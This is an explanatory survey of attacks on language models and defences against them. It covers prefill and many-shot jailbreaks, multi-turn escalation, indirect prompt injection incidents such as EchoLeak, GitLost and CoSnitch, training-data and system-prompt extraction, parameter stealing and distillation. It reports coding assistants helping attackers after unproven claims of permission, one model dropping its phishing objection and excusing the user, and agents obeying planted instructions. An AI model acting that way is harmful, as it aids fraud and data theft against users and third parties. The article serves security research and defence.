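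Starting an answer with a refusal phrase greatly reduced harmful answers even in a model without safety training. Without such a phrase, that model, Llama-2-7B, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With one, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

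Nothing in the usual training discourages this shortcut. The example answers that people write do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model receives ratings only for answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

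To see whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They trained the Llama model further on these and on harmless examples meant to preserve its usefulness. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 330 harmful requests before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 tokens of harmful text | 42.1% | 2.8% |
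| Starting the answer with 40 tokens of harmful text | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling answers under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Training aimed at later tokens only slightly worsened the model's answers to ordinary requests, with its win rate against a fixed comparison model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also weakened several different attacks, which supports the idea that shallow safety training leaves models vulnerable. But about half of the previously successful suffix attacks still worked, so shallow training cannot be the whole explanation. Shallow training also helps explain why a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals.

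Writing the first words of a model's answer requires some control over its output. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, and in 2024 Anthropic also offered it to developers using Claude. Other attackers have to get the model to write the opening itself, as Wei and colleagues did when they tested agreeable phrases.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent evidence about newer models. Under its proposed defence, the model still decides early whether to answer, but is trained to assess the request first so that safety no longer depends on a fragile opening phrase.

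### Learning from the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters. If a user supplies several sentences with their translations and then adds a new sentence, the model will usually translate it. Attackers can exploit this by filling a prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The model then tends to comply with the real request that follows.

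*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) tested this attack on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A few examples usually had little effect, but hundreds could override the safety training. Prompts that long had only recently become possible, as the longest input that language models could take grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, to as many as ten million.

The effect followed a power law. Let *n* be the number of examples and *L* the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. *L* falls as that answer becomes more likely. The relationship was roughly

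*L*(*n*) = *C* *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *C* sets the starting level and *α* sets how quickly additional examples take effect. If *α* were 0.5, for instance, four times as many examples would halve *L*.

Under this formula, a defence can also appear to work without solving the problem. If further training doubles *C* but leaves *α* unchanged, a prompt of the old length is less likely to succeed. But if *α* is 0.5, four times as many examples bring *L* back to its former value. Only a lower *α* would make the examples themselves less effective. According to Schaeffer, who co-wrote the study, training models against the attack merely raised the number of examples the attack needed.

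Lowering *α* without making the model less useful may be hard. Schaeffer notes that learning from harmless examples often follows the same kind of power law, which suggests that the attack relies on an ability users want. The published success rates are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack works today. But newer models can still learn from examples, and many accept very long inputs.

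Gradual escalation probably benefits from the same tendency to continue a pattern. The attacker starts with an innocent question and moves in small steps towards a prohibited one. The model's earlier answers remain in its input, so each new request follows a series of requests that the model has already answered.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the technology company Cisco tested how well 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI resist attacks over several turns. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts and analysed 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could respond to refusals, adopt a persona or approach the goal gradually.

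Single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks within conversations succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Across all models, gradual escalation succeeded in 20.04% of attempts and role-play in 29.89%, the highest rate of the five strategies compared. Role-play therefore remained a threat three years after Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt.

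More turns did not always help the attacker. Attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often in conversations than with single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points. The success rate of conversational attacks on one xAI model fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when its reasoning mode was on. The drop might have occurred because the model had time to assess a request before answering, but the test did not examine the cause.

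The study's design limits how far these figures apply to real products. Conley and Chang's team deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed, and they tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a product might add. They did not recheck the labels that recorded each success. Most combinations of model and harmful topic had only five attacks, too few for a reliable comparison. The rates are per attack, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations in which an attacker eventually succeeded may have been higher.

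In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on Cisco's work. Researchers had gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their safeguards and obtained information about biological weapons within five turns. The article's headline gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest rate in Conley and Chang's report. Because that report covers many kinds of harmful request, the figure should not be read as the success rate for questions about biological weapons.

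### Claims the model cannot check

Some jailbreaks rely on a plain lie rather than special wording. In dual-use work such as security testing, an intruder can claim to be an authorised tester, and the model has only the text of the claim to judge by. Rejecting every such claim would turn away honest testers, but accepting them all would also help intruders.

Early public jailbreaks were more elaborate. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of these had been online for more than 240 days. The security company Bitsight found prompts from 2023 still circulating on forums in 2026, though they may no longer work.

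Publicly shared prompts may differ from what criminals type. For more direct evidence, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Cisco Talos, analysed records from attackers who used coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini in *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). The attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

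Talos found that most of the time, attackers simply said they had permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers claimed to own the computers they were targeting. Others described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. They often didn't have to provide proof.

In one case, a man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model correctly objected that the messages misrepresented his relationship with the recipients, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He then claimed in a single sentence, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of his service. The model dropped its objection and even supplied an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

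Some attackers stored their claims of authorization for reuse. Many assistants can save notes that the software adds to later conversations, and one fraudster used this feature to record that every target was already approved, so he did not have to argue the point again in each session. Stored permission and prompt injection both exploit the lack of separation between instructions and other text, but here the user planted the text himself.

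An attacker can hide a harmful purpose, without lying about it, by splitting the task into parts that look harmless. A request to list a company's servers or test a password may be reasonable on its own. Talos describes an attack system called Hephaestus that divided its work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused. A safeguard that checks each request separately cannot detect this kind of plan.

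Models sometimes refused too late. An attacker who said he was testing his home network got a model to write software for flooding servers with traffic. The conversation later suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already written the basic tool. Another attacker switched to a model without safety training after a firm refusal, and that model did the work.

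These records are unusually good evidence of real behaviour, but they come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use other methods. Talos could not always tell criminals from legitimate testers. Some models asked for proof of authorisation or refused to alter a live system. Because most of the work involved software, where dual-use requests are common, the records do not show that claiming to have permission would be enough to get help with a biological weapon.

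### How useful the answers are

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a useful answer. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success and did not score its accuracy, although they thought many responses looked informative. In 2024, Souly and colleagues challenged this kind of counting in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced a test that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. They found that earlier evaluations had often exaggerated the success of jailbreaks, and that attacks that overcame refusals tended to make models less capable.

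Jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate, but this loss is hard to measure with harmful questions because researchers would need to verify dangerous answers. For *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues instead trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, then jailbroke them and compared their answers with known solutions. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% under some attacks, but the loss varied widely, even between attacks that were about equally good at overcoming refusals.

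Niloy and Rahaman's results support the same conclusion. Their judge rated 62.3% of answers to disguised requests at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% fully harmful, meaning that they contained usable harmful content. The rest of the 62.3% were incomplete or heavily qualified. Treating 62.3% as the chance of getting working instructions would greatly overestimate the danger from these small models.

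The objection is much weaker for attacks that don't change the task. A cipher or an elaborate fiction gives the model extra work and may distort the question, but a false claim of permission does neither, so there is less reason to expect a worse answer. The attackers in the Talos records could also run the code they received, report errors and ask for corrections. Some ended up with working tools despite many faults along the way.

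Talos found that novices could use AI assistance to produce malicious software that technically worked, but they struggled to improve it. Experts used the same kind of assistance to build highly effective systems. How much a jailbreak helps therefore depends on the user's skill as well as the answer. An incomplete answer may be useless to a beginner but still save an expert a lot of work.

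## Instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that somebody else's model will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and office software. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the attacker prompted the model directly, as a jailbreaker does.

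The attack begins when the software around the model adds the attacker's text to the input. The model then treats part of that text as an instruction. If following the instruction requires a tool, the software runs the tool with whatever permissions the user has granted. A user who only asked for a summary of a page may notice nothing.

Attackers can put the instructions on a web page and push it up the search results, email them to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail, or trick people into copying them from a website into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, followed instructions on the page open in the user's browser even when the user could not see them. They also attacked code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4.

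Researchers who demonstrated attacks through hidden instructions compared reading a stranger's text with running a stranger's program. Unlike most attacks on image classifiers, these require little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker can often just state a goal, such as stealing data, sending users to scam sites or falsifying summaries, and leave the model to work out the details. An injection could even spread like a computer worm if an email assistant read it and sent copies to other people whose assistants did the same. The researchers showed that many of these attacks were possible, but did not measure how often they would succeed.

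### Why the database remedy does not carry over

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks can mislead developers.

Suppose a recruitment company tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application. This looks like SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent by keeping database commands separate from users' text. Remedies for several other security flaws also separate instructions from data. For example, some processors mark each area of memory as holding one or the other and enforce the separation.

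A language model cannot enforce such a separation, because it receives the company's instruction and the CV as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases, but David C points out that these measures add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. They make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection entirely. The post therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way.

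David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. For instance, a program allowed to overwrite any file might overwrite one that the person using it has no right to change. A programmer can usually fix this by making the program check that person's rights. A model is harder to fix because it cannot reliably identify whose instruction it is following. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use. If that risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice.

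David C fears that as companies build language models into most of their applications, they will face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without adding protection. Safe defaults became common only after about a decade of leaks.

### Three conditions for stealing data

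An injection can steal data only if the agent has something to steal and a way to send it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces this to a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker.

The external channel can be less obvious than email. Loading an image from a website sends a request to that site, and the address in the request can contain stolen text. Clicking a link can do the same.

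Agents that review computer code often have all three capabilities. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets strangers report problems and propose changes to public projects. *GitInject* (2026), a study of code-review agents, explains that they have to read this material to do their job. It adds that they usually also hold a key to the project's code storage, can post comments that others can read and can run commands.

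Users can also create the combination by accident. Many assistants support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A user may add one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. Each may be reasonable alone, and neither tool's maker controls which other tools the user adds.

Willison is sceptical of products that promise to catch, say, 95% of injections, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Removing one of the three capabilities is more reliable, but it only protects against data theft. An agent with no access to private data could still delete a file or pay a scammer.

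### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions then made Copilot put sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The table shows how the attack met each of Willison's conditions and which protection failed.

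| Condition | In EchoLeak | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Emails, chats and files that the employee was allowed to read | Copilot processed an outsider's email in the same input as internal documents |
| Untrusted content | An email that looked like ordinary business correspondence | Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections did not flag it |
| External channel | An image that loaded automatically | A filter missed one way of writing links, and a Microsoft service on the list of approved sites passed the request on |

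The attack needed all of these failures. If the image had not loaded automatically, for instance, the employee would have had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral describe the result as a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms, and recommend separating external emails from internal documents as well as repairing the filters.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft reportedly also let organisations restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some situations. This restores a boundary between external and internal content, but Copilot may then miss information that the employee needs.

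Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call it the first known case in which a prompt injection stole data from a production system. That claim is doubtful, because Willison lists similar demonstrations against commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak stands out mainly because it required no click and got past several protections that Microsoft had built against such attacks.

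After one route was repaired, researchers at the security company Varonis found SearchLeak, which could take data from Copilot's enterprise search after one click. The Next Web reported that it was the same class of flaw as EchoLeak and worked despite the enterprise product's extra protections. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* offers a reason such flaws recur. Copilot needs private data and untrusted content to do its normal work, so most repairs focus on the external channel, the only one of the three that Microsoft can realistically control.

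### Researchers' demonstrations in 2026

Security researchers broke into several more agents in 2026, usually to report a flaw before criminals could use it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that each did so in a different way over about ten days in July.

One target was Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension could forge the mouse click that starts one of nine built-in tasks, including tasks that read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome failed to check whether the click was real. The other extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website, according to The Hacker News (2026). This was not an indirect prompt injection, because no hidden text misled the model.

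Anthropic had already stopped outside extensions from submitting their own prompts, limiting them to the fixed set of tasks. Manifold said the remaining gap was still open in July. TechRadar reported that Anthropic classified a related finding as informational, arguing that only its own systems created the input. Manifold disagreed and said the code behind both problems had not changed in eight later releases.

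Another July case, GitLost, was a true indirect injection. Researchers at Noma Labs posted what looked like a routine request in a public GitHub project. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes how a single post could make GitHub's agent leak code from private projects. The case fit Willison's combination because the agent read a stranger's text, had access to private code and could publish a reply. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes, however, that the attack relied on a badly configured workflow.

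In August, Microsoft fixed CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis had reported about eight months earlier. Opening a specially made link ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's Copilot session. Sri Lanka CERT's advisory, *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), lists emails, calendar entries, file summaries and past conversations among the data at risk. The attacker could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they might affect later sessions. The advisory reports no evidence of criminal use.

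The same week, Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa published an attack on Grok, xAI's model. He encrypted malicious instructions on a web page, and Grok decrypted them while summarising it. The attack exposed chats and other personal information. Encryption would hide the instructions from filters that scan a page before the model processes it. Greshake and colleagues had anticipated this weakness in 2023. xAI had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data on 20 August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

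### Injections found in use

To measure how common these attacks are outside demonstrations, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected computers brought the total to about 15,400. The real number is probably higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording.

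Website owners had placed about 81% of the injections in the archive, many to keep AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors. Others tried to improve a company's reputation. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

The injections also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing injections. When the software converted a page to plain text, some smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When it kept cues about the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Even a low rate could matter for an agent that reads thousands of pages, and these figures are for common injections, not ones that a determined attacker had refined.

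Google ran a similar search of an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. It had to exclude many false matches, since articles about prompt injection often quote examples. Google found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, as Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports. Some were meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer. Google thought these were unlikely to work and attributed most of what it found to individuals experimenting or playing pranks.

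*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two other campaigns, both clearly fraudulent, that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, a page disguised as documentation for a programming library contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, with payment going to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, with instructions for agents to treat the fake site as authoritative.

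Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. Two models rated the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison. The results suggest that the choice of model matters and that a trusted reference can help, but they come from one company's test setup and do not show how commercial browser agents would perform.

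Microsoft (2026) also found injections in public GitHub projects that used AI tools from several vendors, including one in a comment that GitHub does not display but the model reads. In February, Microsoft reported that 31 companies were trying to plant instructions in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that researchers found more than 50 examples in 60 days of email traffic.

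The evidence of actual losses is much weaker than the evidence of attempts. No criminals are known to have used EchoLeak or CoSnitch, researchers carried out the attacks on GitHub and Grok, and the payments in Zscaler's test came from Zscaler's own agent. None of these cases has a publicly identified victim. But some thefts may go unnoticed because an agent sending stolen data can appear to be working normally, as Sri Lanka CERT warns about CoSnitch.

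### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can make injections less effective by training the model to follow their instructions before any others. Researchers often test such defences with *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces in which agents manage email, book travel, use a bank account or work in a chat program. It has 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 goals for an attacker, such as getting the agent to forward a security code. A good defence keeps the attacker from reaching these goals while the agent still completes the user's tasks.

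*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested this kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. On AgentDojo's easiest tasks, training on suitable examples cut the attack success rate from 4.24% to 0.91%, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to zero. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 24.85% to 31.82% after the first stage, then fell to 28.18% after the second.

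This is encouraging because the model became safer without becoming less useful. But it still failed at more than two thirds of the users' tasks, so its low attack success rate may partly reflect the model being unable to carry out the attacker's tasks, which a more capable agent could complete more often.

Developers can also help a model recognise outside text without retraining it. In spotlighting, the software marks retrieved text as data. In another method, the software repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the attacker's text does not come last. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared these methods and an injection detector on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in tests where the attacker knew about the agent's tools.

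| Defence | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Injection detector | 32.0% |
| Marking retrieved text | 66.2% |
| Repeating the request | 69.9% |

Marking the text and repeating the request both increased how much useful work the agent did, probably because it abandoned fewer of the user's tasks. The detector nearly halved the useful work, so a defence can block attacks and still make the agent much less useful. Flaws in the test also affect these percentages. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill that the user wants to pay, so the agent can't complete the task whatever defence is used.

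Source ranking can also fail when an attacker's prompt appears to come from the user. CoSnitch delivered the attacker's prompt through the user's own session, so a model that ranked the user's instructions above web pages would have given the prompt the same priority as the user's instructions.

### Asking the user

An agent can also ask for approval before it does anything important. In the default mode of Claude for Chrome, a forged click still brought up an approval box, so the attack could not proceed unnoticed. Users who choose the "Act without asking" mode to avoid interruptions lose this protection.

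Asking the user for approval works only if the software treats the harmful step as an action that needs it. EchoLeak sent data out when an image loaded, and programs do not normally ask permission to display an image. Utevsky recommends asking for consent whenever an agent contacts a new destination, and showing the user exactly what it is about to send. Cyber Security News reports that he also proposes keeping fetched pages away from powerful tools and raising an alarm if an agent reads untrusted content, runs code and then makes an unexpected connection.

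### Limiting what an agent can combine

Willison advises users to avoid combining all three capabilities. Meta's "Rule of Two" is a version of this advice for developers. It says an agent should have no more than two such capabilities unless a person supervises it. For example, an agent might read public web pages and send messages but have no access to private files.

David C recommends a more flexible rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's post in the GitLost case could have opened only the public projects that the stranger could already see. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if the model followed the malicious instruction.

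However, many useful tasks need the prohibited combination. People want an email assistant to read a message from a stranger, look up something in their files and send a reply. Under a strict rule, the assistant would have to leave at least one of these steps to the user.

### Separating control from data

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep more of this usefulness by dividing the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot change the program.

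Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a meeting date in an email and add it to their calendar. The planning model writes a program that fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the date, and creates the calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files, that instruction may affect the quarantined model's output. But the program has no step for forwarding files, so it won't forward them.

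This resembles a parameterised query, because the system fixes the command before the untrusted text arrives. The email could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong date, which the program would then put in the calendar. In a program that sends a document, a false value might select the wrong file or recipient. Some researchers therefore work on information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go.

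On AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than marking retrieved text, repeating the request or limiting the tools in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The loss is likely to be greater for tasks that an agent can't plan without reading the retrieved text. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in an online installation guide, the guide has to influence what the agent does next. The system must either refuse part of the task or let untrusted text affect its actions.

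In larger systems, agents pass text to each other, so an injection in a database might reach the agent that searches it and then the agent that coordinates the work. CaMeL treats this text as untrusted at both points, so the text gains no authority by coming from another agent.

### Whether the problem can be solved

Many security specialists think that no complete solution exists for current language models. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) goes further, saying that language models cannot fix the root cause. It compares filters to a crash barrier on a dangerous bend that engineers should have banked instead.

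The more optimistic view is that the surrounding system can be safe even if the model is not. Willison quotes a principle from work on secure agent designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. CaMeL is one attempt to apply this principle, and Willison calls it a promising direction. He notes that such designs do not protect users who combine tools themselves.

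These views conflict less than they seem, because David C expects models to remain confusable but still recommends limits that ordinary software can enforce. The harder disagreement is whether better training could make those limits unnecessary. The zero attack success rate on AgentDojo's easiest tasks is some evidence that it could, but that result comes from a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks are a harder test.

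Limits on actions also cannot protect an agent whose job is to inform its user. If someone asks for a summary of a company's reviews, the agent has to use text written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in that text may change the summary without causing the agent to call any tool. The user could then make a bad decision even though the agent never exceeded its permissions.

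## Extracting stored data and removing safety training

An injection can steal only data the agent can open. A model's parameters also hold some data from its training, and anyone who can send the model questions can try to extract that data. Competitors may want to copy the model's abilities, since training on its answers costs much less than developing those abilities independently. Someone who can train the model further, on their own computers or through the developer's service, can remove its refusals.

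### Why models memorise text

During training, a program adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the loss

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log P<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of the training text. A model that knew every training document by heart would minimise it. Researchers used to think that large language models memorised very little, because these models predict new text almost as well as the text they trained on.

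Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, found exceptions to this average. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, and selected 1,800 that were suspiciously predictable. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. Of these, 46 were non-news passages that named people, and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. The researchers also recovered 1,450 lines of one program.

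Model size and repetition in the training data both affected how much GPT-2 reproduced. One web page in the training data listed the same links many times. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link in the test that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest version reproduced none without extra help.

### Text that ChatGPT seemed to have forgotten

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a training text *x* as extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt *p* that makes the model produce *x* exactly. The paper counts only matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, newly written news articles never shared more than 25 tokens with older text, so accidental 50-token matches were unlikely.

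In early tests of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model without chat training. The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce raw web text. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it. They estimated that a richer attacker could extract about a gigabyte, assuming that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same pattern as that of a much smaller open model.

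Nasr and colleagues also gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already revealed and asked it to continue them. It continued 3.5% correctly, compared with 75% for the related model without chat training. Chat training had made the passages harder to extract but had not erased them, so a privacy test that relies on ordinary requests can miss most of what a model has memorised.

The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. In December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging such requests as a possible violation of its terms. Blocking the requests leaves the memorised text in the model's parameters. The attack did not work on the other production models the researchers tried.

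Language models still memorise some of their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract fourteen books from four commercial models. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro continue a book typically cost less than a dollar. The study covers too few books to show how much these models memorise in general, and it does not rank them by how well they resist extraction.

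Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data or by using differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one example can influence the model. Carlini and colleagues note that this method usually reduces accuracy and lengthens training. The danger is greater for a company that trains a model on its customers' emails or medical records than it was in these experiments, where most of the text was already public.

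### Leaked instructions and hidden reasoning

Users also try to extract the system prompt. In February 2023, a student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were genuine. Two years later, users of xAI's Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI acknowledged the instruction and removed it.

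A leaked system prompt can therefore expose a policy the company would rather not discuss. It may also describe the model's tools, which helps someone planning an injection. But it contains no parameters or training data, and reveals little about refusal training or separate classifiers. The model may also invent a plausible prompt, so a leak is more credible if separate conversations produce the same text. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. OWASP, a non-profit group that issues security guidance, advises developers to assume users can read the prompt and to keep passwords and access rules out of it.

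Hidden reasoning is more valuable. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. The full text records how the model reached its answer, which makes it good training material for a competitor's model.

### Recovering part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered some of the parameters of commercial models from their outputs. The last step of a language model turns an internal list of *d* numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

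*z* = *W h*.

The matrix *W* has one row per token, often tens of thousands, but only *d* columns. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most *d* independent ways, however many questions someone asks. With enough scores, an outsider can work out *d* and then recover *W*, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The researchers recovered this matrix for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found that *d* was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the numerical detail that their services return. The attack recovered only one of the many layers in each model, so it could not produce a working copy of any of them.

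### Distillation campaigns in 2026

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies abilities without recovering any parameters. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in secret and against the competitor's terms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run thousands of accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba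 of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

The numbers grew again in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
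| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The periods differ, and some exchanges may not have been used for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded material included passwords and surveillance data that the customers didn't know they were sending to an American company.

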